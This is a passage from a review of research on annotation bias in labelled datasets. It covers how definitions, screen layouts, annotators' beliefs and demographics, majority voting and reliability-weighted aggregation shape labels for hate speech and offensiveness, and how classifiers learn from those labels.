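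Switching to a rival definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as rewording did, across all six concepts and all three models. One provider of protest data revised its definition between 2021 and 2024, and that revision alone cut the share of texts labelled as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points. Hate speech was the least sensitive concept, perhaps because the comments were a random sample and most would be harmless under any of the definitions. The study did not test people, who may follow a definition less closely than a model does, and it did not train classifiers on the labels.

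### Labelling facts and judging violations

Suppose a forum bans obscene language. Its owners could ask annotators whether each comment contains obscene language and have a program count every "yes" as a violation, or they could show annotators the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the two methods give different results, although logically they should agree, and that classifiers trained on answers to the factual question are harsher.

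The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in apartments and a set of guidelines for forum comments. Each rule prohibited three features. A comment broke the guidelines if it was negative about a sensitive characteristic such as race or religion, if it was threatening, or if it was obscene. For each rule there were 2,000 items, which were photos except in the case of the comments. Twenty people answered the factual questions about each item without seeing the rule. Another twenty saw the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual labels "descriptive", but they don't mean what Röttger and colleagues mean. Asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech would count as a factual question here.)

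The factual answers produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. It was generally larger for items that people found hard to judge. The comments, the only text in the study, gave the weakest result. Only 3.5% of individual comments got significantly different labels from the two groups, which a test with a 5% error rate could produce by chance. The evidence for a difference in comments therefore comes from the average over all 2,000.

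Some gap is to be expected because an item counts as a violation if an annotator says yes to any of three questions, so mistakes add up. If an annotator wrongly says yes 5% of the time on each question, about 14% of harmless items will be counted as violations. But this can't fully explain the gap, because for 11 of the 12 features in the study, people who judged the rule were also less likely to tick the feature itself.

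Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. To test whether "high skin exposure" means something different once people know that the clothes are for an office, they had a third group answer the factual questions with that context. The gap remained. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. For example, a person might agree that "muppet" is an insulting name and still not want to punish the editor who wrote it.

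One weakness is that the researchers did not assign people strictly at random. They released the tasks in successive batches and barred anyone who had worked on one version from doing another. The groups could therefore have differed, although the effect persisted when the researchers controlled for age and gender.

The researchers then trained one set of classifiers on the factual labels and another on the rule judgments, and tested both against rule judgments of new items. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and had a higher false positive rate under all four rules. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from randomly corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels. On the comments, switching to rule judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. However, results on the comments varied a lot between training runs,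 and the improvement was not significant in every test.

The classifiers may have enlarged the difference. In a preliminary analysis, the two comment classifiers' predicted violation rates differed by 13.5% for comments that mention men and 14.6% for those that mention women, while the gap in the labels for all comments was under 8%. These figures cover different sets of comments, so they are only weak evidence of amplification. A classifier could amplify the difference by picking the likelier label each time. If 55% of factual answers and 45% of rule judgments count a certain kind of comment as a violation, a classifier trained on the factual answers would flag all such comments, and one trained on the rule judgments would flag none.

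Calling the harsher classifier wrong assumes that the rule judgments are the right standard. That is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce human moderators' decisions. A forum that wants no obscene language, however mild, might prefer the factual labels.

### Five versions of one screen

Annotators can also give different labels when the question and definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) relabelled 3,000 English tweets from an older hate speech dataset using five versions of the same task. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and randomly assigned each person to one version.

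Everyone read the same tutorial, with the same definitions and examples. Each person then decided, for up to 50 tweets, whether the tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. A tweet could contain both. Only the arrangement of the two questions differed. Three people labelled each tweet in each version, with these results:

| Version | What annotators did | Offensive | Hate speech |
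|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | Ticked "hate speech", "offensive language", both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Paired screens, hate first | Answered on hate speech, then on offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Paired screens, offensive first | The same in reverse order | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two rounds, hate first | Went through all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
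| Two rounds, offensive first | The same in reverse order | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators who used the single screen applied the offensive-language label about seven percentage points less often than those who used paired screens. The single screen's majority labels for offensive language also agreed least with those of the other versions. Use of the hate speech label differed most clearly between the two-round versions (32% to 34%) and the rest (27% to 30%).

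Because Kern and colleagues assigned people at random, the five groups should differ only by chance, and the researchers found no meaningful imbalance in their demographics. Any difference too large to be chance must come from the screen. Random assignment doesn't show which version gives the right labels or which feature of a screen caused the difference. The single screen differs from the paired screens in several ways at once: people tick boxes instead of answering two separate questions, and they see both labels side by side.

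Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the labels together led them to distinguish more sharply between hate speech and offensive language. The hate speech box came first, and the single screen mainly reduced the number of offensive language labels, which is consistent with people stopping after one tick. Testing this would have required a sixth version with the boxes in reverse order, which they say in retrospect they should have included.

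### Classifiers trained on each version

Kern and colleagues next trained BERT, the language model used in several of the inference studies, separately on each version's labels. They trained on 2,250 tweets and tested on another 750. They kept all three labels for each tweet instead of taking a majority vote, and repeated the training ten times from different random starting points. The table shows the average balanced accuracy when they tested each classifier on labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. A perfect score is impossible here because annotators often gave the same tweet different labels.

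| Training labels from | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Paired screens, hate first | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Paired screens, offensive first | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Two rounds, hate first | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Two rounds, offensive first | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The differences are small, but the single screen again comes last for offensive language. The classifier trained on its labels did worse than the others on every version's test labels, including its own. If the screen had only made annotators more reluctant to use the label, the classifier should have learned that reluctance and done well on test labels from the same screen. The screen may also have made the labels less consistent, and so harder to learn. More generally, classifiers did no better on the version they had trained on than on the others. This is surprising because in Reidsma and Carletta's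 simulation, a classifier gained from test labels with the same skew as its training labels. But the skews here are much smaller than the heavy overuse of a label that they simulated.

Classifiers can be equally accurate yet flag different tweets, so the researchers also compared their predictions directly. For offensive language, the classifier trained on labels from the single screen agreed with the other four at an alpha of only 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. This is the study's best evidence that a choice of layout carried over into a trained model. For hate speech, every pair scored between 0.75 and 0.84, and no version stood out. The paper doesn't report how many tweets each classifier flagged, so it doesn't show whether the single-screen classifier was also more lenient.

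### Could the differences be noise?

Neural networks trained on the same data can give different answers, because training starts from random values and goes through the examples in random order. The accuracy scores are averages over ten runs, which removes much of this variation. However, the researchers did not report how much the runs varied, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of one or two points in hate speech accuracy is due to chance. They also plotted accuracy against the amount of training data, and found that one version needed more data before its accuracy on hate speech began to improve. This result is less reliable than the averages because they trained only one classifier for each point on the curves.

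Repeated training can't remove the effect of chance differences between the groups of annotators, because all ten classifiers for a version learned from the same 180 or so people. If the rate at which annotators find hate speech has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, two groups of this size would differ by a point or two even if they used identical screens. The seven-point gaps in the label rates are much larger than that. The 1.4-point gap in hate speech labels between the two paired versions is within that range, although Kern and colleagues report it as significant (p < 0.01) in a test that accounts for each person having given many labels.

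Kern and colleagues did not run any version twice with different people, which would have measured this luck directly. For offensive language, the other four versions provide a rough substitute. Their classifiers learned from labels by different people using different screens and still agreed at 0.86 or above. Luck in the choice of annotators and in training affected those comparisons too, so it probably doesn't explain why the single screen did so much worse. Hate speech shows no such contrast, and the disagreement between classifiers could be mostly noise.

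In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), four of the original researchers returned to the same tweets. They calculated that the variance in label rates across the five human versions was 13 to 15 times what would be expected from drawing 3,000 tweets at random. That doesn't answer the objection about annotators, because all five groups labelled the same tweets and chance came in through the choice of annotators.

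Their new experiment does include repeats, but with language models as the annotators. Seven models labelled the tweets in 12 layouts, three times each. The layouts varied in whether the model got one tweet or six at a time, whether it answered both questions together, and whether it had to state its confidence. The median kappa between a model's runs was 0.91 within the same layout and 0.76 between layouts, so the layout mattered more than random variation between runs.

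The experiment supports the general claim that layout affects labels, but doesn't confirm the direction of any particular effect. Asking both questions together made people give the offensive label about 6 points less often, but made the models give it 2.7 points more often. Reiter and colleagues trained no classifiers on these labels, so the evidence that layout affects a trained classifier still comes mainly from the 2023 experiment.

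A better data collection design would separate the effects of annotators, texts and screens from the start. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), Chew, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter recommend that dataset makers collect repeated judgments and have the same annotators work under different conditions. They expect the extra cost to be modest.

### Order, practice and fatigue

The two paired versions differ only in which question comes first. People gave the hate speech label slightly more often when the hate speech question came first, and the order made almost no difference to how often they gave the offensive language label. An earlier experiment by the same group, which Jacob Beck and colleagues published in 2022, found a much larger order effect. According to Kern and colleagues, annotators in that experiment labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3%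 when it came second.

The two experiments gave opposite results for the single screen. In the earlier one, annotators found offensive language in 40.0% of tweets when both labels were on one screen, and in 34% to 35% when the questions were on separate screens. In the later one, the single screen had the lowest rate. Researchers therefore can't assume that a single screen always makes annotators apply the labels less often, or correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

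In the two-round versions, people saw up to 50 tweets and then the same tweets again, and they gave both labels less often in the second round. The rate for hate speech was 33.5% when that label came first and 31.8% when it came second. For offensive language, the rates were 59.0% and 54.4%. Classifiers for offensive language also scored lower when tested on second-round labels than on first-round labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that people were bored or tired by the second round, but they had not tested this.

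*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that annotators also speed up over roughly their first 25 tweets. Someone who starts a second round after 50 tweets is therefore more practised as well as more tired, and has already read every tweet with the other question in mind. Label rates can't separate these effects. Kern and colleagues propose recording response times and mouse movements, which might show whether people had stopped reading carefully.

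Since none of the five layouts was clearly best, they suggest using several within one project. Parmar and colleagues similarly propose showing each annotator a different random selection of examples in the instructions. Mixing the five layouts equally would have given a dataset in which about 56% of the labels were "offensive", somewhere in the middle of the range. That protects a project from an unusual layout, but if every layout biases labels in the same direction, the combined dataset will have that bias too.

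### Screens for comparing chatbot answers

There is much less evidence about the screens used to collect preference pairs. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes their design as more art than science, because researchers have not studied the effects of small changes well. Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, lets them declare a tie, which NVIDIA's scale did not allow. The number of points on the scale is another choice that may affect what a chatbot learns.

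*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives some reason to expect that screen design and training can affect annotators' preference labels. In its experiments, people compared sequences of actions in a task where the researchers had fixed the reward for each action. Changing the interface or training people beforehand shifted the preferences they expressed, even though the rewards stayed the same. Choosing between two chatbot answers is a different kind of judgment, with no fixed reward to compare it to, so these experiments can't show how large the effect would be there.

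## Annotators' identities, beliefs and experience

Two people can see the same screen and the same definition and still label a comment differently, because they bring different opinions and experience to it. Label skew results when most of a project's annotators share a trait that affects their labels. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a political party or a first language, as Kern and colleagues could assign them to a screen, so most of the evidence about annotators comes from comparing people who already differ. Such comparisons can't prove that a trait caused the difference in labels.

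### Beliefs about race

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were hostile to Black people. Five were in African American English (AAE), a variety common among, but not limited to, African Americans. The other five contained swear words but insulted no group. The researchers wanted personal opinions, so they did not define "offensive" or "racist".

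After rating the posts, participants answered questions about their politics and about seven attitudes: racist beliefs, support for free speech even when it offends, belief that hate speech does harm, traditionalism, belief in "correct" English, empathy and altruism. The scale for racist beliefs measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The table shows how some of these traits correlated with a person's average rating of each kind of post. A dash means no significant correlation.

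| Trait | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | AAE posts: racist | Swearing: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for offensive free speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (not quite significant) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

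Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation in how racist they found the AAE posts. No trait correlated significantly with how offensive people found the AAE posts.

The large correlations may be somewhat inflated. One of the anti-Black posts asks why there is no white history month, and a person who denies racial inequality may agree with it. The scale and the rating then measure nearly the same opinion. Participants also filled in the scales after rating the posts, so the ratings could have influenced their answers.

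Annotators' own race mattered much less than their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but not as significantly more racist. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate AAE as more toxic, but found no significant difference in how offensive the two groups thought it was (the gap was 0.14 standard deviations). Because only about 83 participants were Black, the true gap could be anything from zero to more than a third of a standard deviation, so the study rules out a large effect of race on these five posts but not a modest one.

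In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, and conservatives rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. Annotators' race again had no significant effect on ratings of AAE. Many of these AAE posts contained swear words or slurs, and conservatives in the first study were harsher on swearing in general, so they may not have been reacting to the dialect.

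### Politics, sexism and labels for misogyny

Right-leaning annotators sometimes apply such labels more often than left-leaning ones. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 American crowd workers check tweets aimed at seven public figures for hatred of women. Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not. Right-leaning workers called 41.5% of them hate speech, and left-leaning workers 28.9%. In a second round, where workers also had to name the kind of hate speech, the figures were 68.1% and 45.4%.

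Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection, tended to use the hate speech label more (correlations of 0.34 and 0.50 in the two rounds). For hostile sexism, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.13. Perhaps people who think women need protecting are quicker to object to insults against women, but the study did not test this. Women used the label more than men in the first round, but there was no significant difference in the second.

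Hettiachchi and colleagues also measured accuracy, as agreement with labels that two of the researchers had written and a third, an expert on discrimination and speech law, had settled. In the first round, left-leaning workers scored 70.3%, right-leaning workers 62.6% and those in the centre 57.5%. The researchers had judged about 64% of the tweets harmless, so a worker who never chose "hate speech" would have scored higher than the average right-leaning worker. The left-leaning workers may have scored higher because they read more carefully or because they shared the researchers' views.

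Interviews with nine other workers suggest that instructions can limit the influence of personal views. Most said they followed instructions even when they disagreed, because otherwise they might not get paid. One said he would use his own idea of hate speech if a task said only "annotate hate speech", but would apply a definition if he got one. A few put their own values first, including a woman who said this sometimes got her into trouble. Sap and colleagues asked annotators for their opinions, so beliefs probably have a smaller effect in datasets whose annotators had detailed guidelines.

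### Classifiers trained on different people's labels

Directly testing whether classifiers learn such differences requires labels from different groups for the same texts. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, used the Wikipedia personal attack dataset, where about half of the annotators (2,190) had given their gender, age, education and first language. For each trait, the researchers divided annotators into two groups and selected comments that at least six people from each group had labelled. They then made three training sets with six labels per comment, one from each group and a mixed set with three labels from each. They trained 20 classifiers on each set, redrawing the labels each time. The table shows average F1 scores on mixed test labels.

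| Trait | Trained on first group | Trained on second group | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men: 0.829 | Women: 0.838 | 0.848 |
| First language | English: 0.816 | Other: 0.764 | 0.772 |
| Age | Under 30: 0.863 | Over 30: 0.883 | 0.879 |
| Education | High school or less: 0.873 | Above high school: 0.839 | 0.850 |

The difference between men and women was not statistically significant (p = 0.83), but the other three differences were. The classifiers trained on native speakers' labels detected more of the attacks than the others did, and were about as good at not flagging harmless comments.

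For language, age and education, the classifiers did not each do best on test labels from their own group, as they should have if the two groups merely had different standards. On the non-native speakers' test labels, the classifiers trained on native speakers' labels scored 0.82, while those trained on non-native speakers' labels scored 0.79. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers missed some attacks, which would make their labels worse for training whichever group's labels were used for testing. The results on education have no equally obvious explanation.

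The study looked at one trait at a time, so a difference by education could be due to age or language. Repeated training runs also can't rule out that the difference came from which annotators happened to be chosen, as with the classifiers trained on different screens.

Expertise seems to matter too. Al Kuwatly and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which classifiers trained on experts' hate speech labels outperformed those trained on amateurs' labels. This doesn't prove that the experts were right, since they may just have been more consistent.

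Trained and untrained annotators may even lean in opposite directions. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 American adults to rate eight social groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on traits like friendliness and intelligence. The same people then labelled 56 posts about these groups from the social network Gab. For every extra point they gave a group for intelligence on an eight-point scale, they labelled posts about it as hate speech 3% more often, or about 23% more often at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Their ratings of a group's warmth made no significant difference.

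The posts came from a dataset of 27,665, labelled by 18 trained research assistants who were mostly young, educated and liberal. There, posts were *more* likely to be labelled hate speech if they mentioned groups stereotyped as incompetent. The researchers suggest that training had made the assistants alert to attacks on marginalised groups, but note that the posts about these groups may actually have been more hateful.

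Finally, they trained three kinds of classifier on the assistants' labels, 100 times each. All three had more false positives on posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The one based on BERT flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist".

These results do not establish that annotators' stereotypes caused the classifiers' errors. In analysing the dataset and the classifiers, the researchers measured stereotypes by how closely a group's name is associated with words for warmth and competence in Wikipedia text. They did not measure what the 18 assistants believed, and had no second set of annotators to compare them with. A classifier may also flag a group's name just because most of the training posts that mention it are hateful, even if every label is correct.

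Sap and colleagues looked for signs of annotators' beliefs in Perspective, a widely used commercial system that scores comments for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who held stronger racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators (p = 0.056 for the difference). On AAE posts, its scores fitted white annotators' ratings slightly better than Black annotators' ratings (p = 0.07). The researchers infer from the first result that Perspective underestimates anti-Black toxicity, much as annotators with stronger racist beliefs do. But correlations don't depend on the overall level of the scores, so they can't show that the scores are too low. Sap and colleagues call this analysis a pilot. Stronger evidence on AAE comes from studies that trace labels in particular datasets into classifiers.

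### How much demographics explain

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built a dataset called POPQUORN to measure demographic effects on several tasks. Their 1,484 annotators came from samples that matched the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. With the other traits held constant, Black annotators' ratings were 0.29 points higher than white annotators', and people in their early sixties gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women, or between levels of education. But in a reading comprehension task, people with graduate degrees did slightly better than those who had only finished high school. Pei and Jurgens conclude that dataset makers should recruit demographically balanced pools of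 annotators.

Their analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people rating more harshly than others. Only 262 people gave the 13,036 offensiveness ratings, so a few harsh raters in a small group could look like a group difference. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the ratings with a separate baseline for each person and found that no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. Age mattered only in combination with the wording, since hateful words raised older people's ratings more. In a second dataset, on hate speech, they again found no clear effect of any single annotator trait. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), an effect of gender also disappeared once the analysis allowed for variation between annotators and between tweets.

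The true effects may not be zero, because Maurer and colleagues screened a very large number of possible effects with a method that deliberately shrinks small ones towards zero. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) also gave each rater a separate baseline, but tested only a few traits in eight datasets on harmful content. Demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) helped predict ratings in six of the eight. On average, they explained about 5% of the differences between raters. The part of the world raters came from, grouped by cultural values, explained about another 5% when tested separately.

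Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that annotators' traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variation in labels across ten datasets. In POPQUORN, they explained 2.9% of the variation for offensiveness and 1.4% for politeness. By comparison, similar traits, together with political attitudes and behaviour, explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

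For the larger set of posts that Sap and colleagues collected, the figure was 4.5%, even though it includes the effect of attitudes. The 33% for racist beliefs is much higher, but it measures something different. It refers to each person's average rating of five anti-Black posts, and averaging smooths out the quirks of single ratings. Hu and Collier's model estimates one effect per trait across all posts, so if a belief lowers ratings of anti-Black posts and raises ratings of posts in AAE, the two effects partly cancel. Traits can therefore matter a good deal for particular texts even when they explain little across a dataset.

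### Predicting one annotator's label

If group differences were a strong guide to individuals, giving a model an annotator's background should help it predict that person's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between the groups at random.

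The real groups were no more useful than the shuffled ones. For men's labels, the F1 score (out of 100) was 68.0 without group components, 67.7 with them and 67.6 with shuffled groups. For women's labels, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. Because the basic model was already trained on each person's labels, the experiment shows that demographics add little to those labels, but not how useful they would be without them.

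In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 on five datasets, including the POPQUORN ratings. The input was the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with the annotator's ID number, or all of these together. For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, demographics improved predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no gain over the text alone.

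Demographic information helped with familiar annotators mainly because it could identify individuals. The gains were largest for people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If only one annotator was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identified her as well as a name would. There was no consistent gain for people who shared their profile with many others.

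All the annotators were American, and the model was given only four traits and no information about attitudes. The results also conflict with a 2023 finding by Fleisig and colleagues, noted by Orlikowski and colleagues, that demographics predicted individual ratings better than ID numbers did. The reason is unclear, though the datasets and model designs differed.

### Why group averages can still matter

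Group averages can differ a lot even when group membership is a poor guide to individuals. If 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size would call a comment an attack, guessing each person's label from their group would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The correlation between group and label is 0.2, so membership explains 0.2², or 4%, of the variation in labels, which is well within the range Hu and Collier found.

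If all nine annotators come from the first group, the majority will call the comment an attack 73% of the time. If they all come from the second group, it will do so 27% of the time. With 99 annotators, the figures are about 98% and 2%. A trait that barely helps to predict one person's answer can therefore determine the label when all the annotators share it.

The reverse mistake, assuming that individuals resemble their group's average, is called the ecological fallacy. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, Black participants rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than white participants did, by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the Black participant would have the higher average rating about 58% of the time.

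### Recruiting by quota

A quota can correct a dataset's averages if it covers a trait that affects the labels. In the example above, raising the first group's share of the pool from 10% to 50% raises the expected share of "attack" labels from 42% to 50%, which matters mainly for borderline comments. Given the evidence from Sap and colleagues, balancing a pool by politics would probably change the labels for AAE more than balancing it by race, and a racially balanced pool could still be politically lopsided.

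Quotas are much less useful for finding out what a group thinks of a particular comment. If 60% of a group would call the comment an attack, the share among six randomly chosen members will typically be off by 20 percentage points, as large as the gap between the two groups. Getting within ten points 95% of the time requires about 92 people from each group for every comment.

Asking a language model to answer as a member of a missing group does not solve the problem. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* that such instructions tended to move models' ratings further from those of the minority groups named. Models may be more useful for deciding where to assign a limited number of human annotators. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the items in their datasets are considered unsafe by raters from some cultural backgrounds but would be labelled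 safe if researchers ignored culture. Language models were unreliable substitutes for those raters, but after training they could identify items on which people from different cultures were likely to disagree.

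## Majority votes and the loss of minority judgments

When several people label a text, researchers usually combine their answers into one label. The rule they use can amplify a bias already in the answers, and it can discard minority judgments even when every annotator was careful and honest.

### How a vote widens a gap

Suppose a dataset contains two types of ambiguous post. Each annotator calls a post of type X offensive with probability 0.6 and a post of type Y offensive with probability 0.4. With one annotator per post, the gap between the types is 20 percentage points. With three annotators, "offensive" wins if all three choose it or if exactly two do. For type X, the probability of this is:

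0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

For type Y, the same sum with 0.4 and 0.6 exchanged gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the gap grows to about 30 points. With five annotators, "offensive" needs three, four or five votes. For type X, that gives:

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.683

The figure for type Y is 0.317, so the gap is about 37 points. By contrast, the average share of "offensive" answers differs by 20 points no matter how many people answer.

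These figures assume that annotators answer independently and that every post of a type is equally likely to strike them as offensive. If 60% of type X posts offended everyone and the other 40% offended nobody, voting would not change the rate. Real posts probably fall between these extremes. The result also depends on the starting rates. If annotators call 20% of one type offensive and 10% of the other, a majority vote of three gives 10.4% and 2.8%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.6, but the first type now gets the label almost four times as often as the second, up from twice as often.

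Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, proved an upper limit on the gap after independent annotators vote. If all the annotators lean the same way, the limit rises with the square root of their number. In the example above, it is 33 points for three annotators and 43 for five, not far above the actual gaps. They conclude that in a small crowd, voting acts as a "bias accumulator rather than a filter". In a large crowd, the gap approaches the one in the true labels if enough annotators are right more often than wrong. This condition fails if no type X post is truly offensive, because annotators are then wrong about these posts 60% of the time.

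### Whose labels the majority overrules

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared each annotator's labels with the majority's in eight tasks. In a set of Reddit comments labelled for emotions, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on disgust, while agreement with the majority was much more even across annotators on joy. On a sentiment task, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. Some of the low scores may come from careless work. Disgust is also a rare label, so a few slips can lower kappa a good deal.

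Only the sentiment data came with annotators' demographics. Agreement with the majority differed significantly only by race, with an average kappa of 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators (p = 0.03). Liberals averaged 0.38, conservatives 0.40 and moderates 0.42, but these differences and the one between men and women could be due to chance. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The reported test also implies about 2,390 scores, although the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If the researchers counted some people more than once, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

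Which groups lose out under majority voting depends on who is in the annotator pool. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled the safety judgments of several demographic groups and compared each model with one trained on majority votes. The models for Generation Z, graduates, women and white people added the least beyond the majority-vote model, and each of these groups was the majority in its category.

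### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, and many later methods build on it. It assumes that every item has one true label and that, given this label, annotators make errors independently. Each annotator m has a table of probabilities, the confusion matrix, which gives the chance h_m(k | c) of answering k when the true label is c. If these chances were known, the best label for an item would be the c with the highest score, a formula that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives as:

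log π_c + Σ_m log h_m(m's answer | c)

Here π_c is the share of items whose true label is c. With two equally common labels, the vote of an annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, while the vote of one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. One annotator of the first kind can therefore outvote five of the second. An annotator who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so their vote for "attack" counts as evidence for "harmless".

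In practice nobody knows the error rates, so the method alternates between two steps, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains:

1. Use the current error rates to calculate how probable each label is for each item.
2. Treat those probabilities as the truth, and use them to recalculate everyone's error rates and how common each label is.

It repeats these steps until the numbers settle.

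This works well if the disagreements are mistakes. Suppose, though, that three annotators from group A and two from group B label every comment in a dataset, and that the groups honestly disagree about 30% of the comments. Because A is the majority, its view becomes the estimated truth. The method might then rate A's members as 95% accurate, allowing for some slips, and B's as 70% accurate. Each vote from A would count for about 2.9, and each vote from B for about 0.8. If one member of A misclicks on a disputed comment and sides with B, B wins a simple vote by three to two, but A wins the weighted vote by 5.9 to 4.6.

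That outcome is right if B's members misunderstood the task, but wrong if their reading was legitimate. The method can't distinguish these cases because it measures reliability by agreement with an estimate that comes mostly from A. For the same reason, it can't detect a bias that most annotators share, and it rates annotators with that bias as more reliable than those without it.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested how well methods for combining labels recover majority and minority opinions, using simulated annotators whose opinions they knew. They put 80% of 150 annotators in a majority group and 20% in a minority, had five annotators label each of 500 items, and varied how often the groups disagreed. Majority voting, the Dawid–Skene method and three related methods all recovered the majority's opinion well, but the more the groups disagreed, the worse they recovered the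 minority's.

NUTMEG, their own method, estimates a separate true label for each group and counts an answer as an error only when it differs from the annotator's own group. It also recovered most of the minority's labels. The simulation favoured NUTMEG because everyone in a group held the same opinion. The method also needs enough labels from the minority. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for the minority's opinions, but at 10%, even fifteen labels per item gave lower accuracy. With real ratings from POPQUORN, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's politeness ratings more closely than the alternatives did. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another.

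### Screening annotators and discarding disputed items

Test questions used to screen annotators can remove minority judgments before any vote. The Wikipedia annotators described earlier had to score at least 70% on ten test questions. Suppose that four fifths of candidates would agree with the researchers on 90% of such questions, and that the other fifth, who read insults differently, would agree on 70%. About 99% of the first group would pass, but only 65% of the second, whose share of the pool would fall from 20% to 14%. Test questions do less harm if they have only one defensible answer. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an inference dataset called CommitmentBank, whose makers wrote control items that clearly called for certain labels and removed the data of people who gave other labels.

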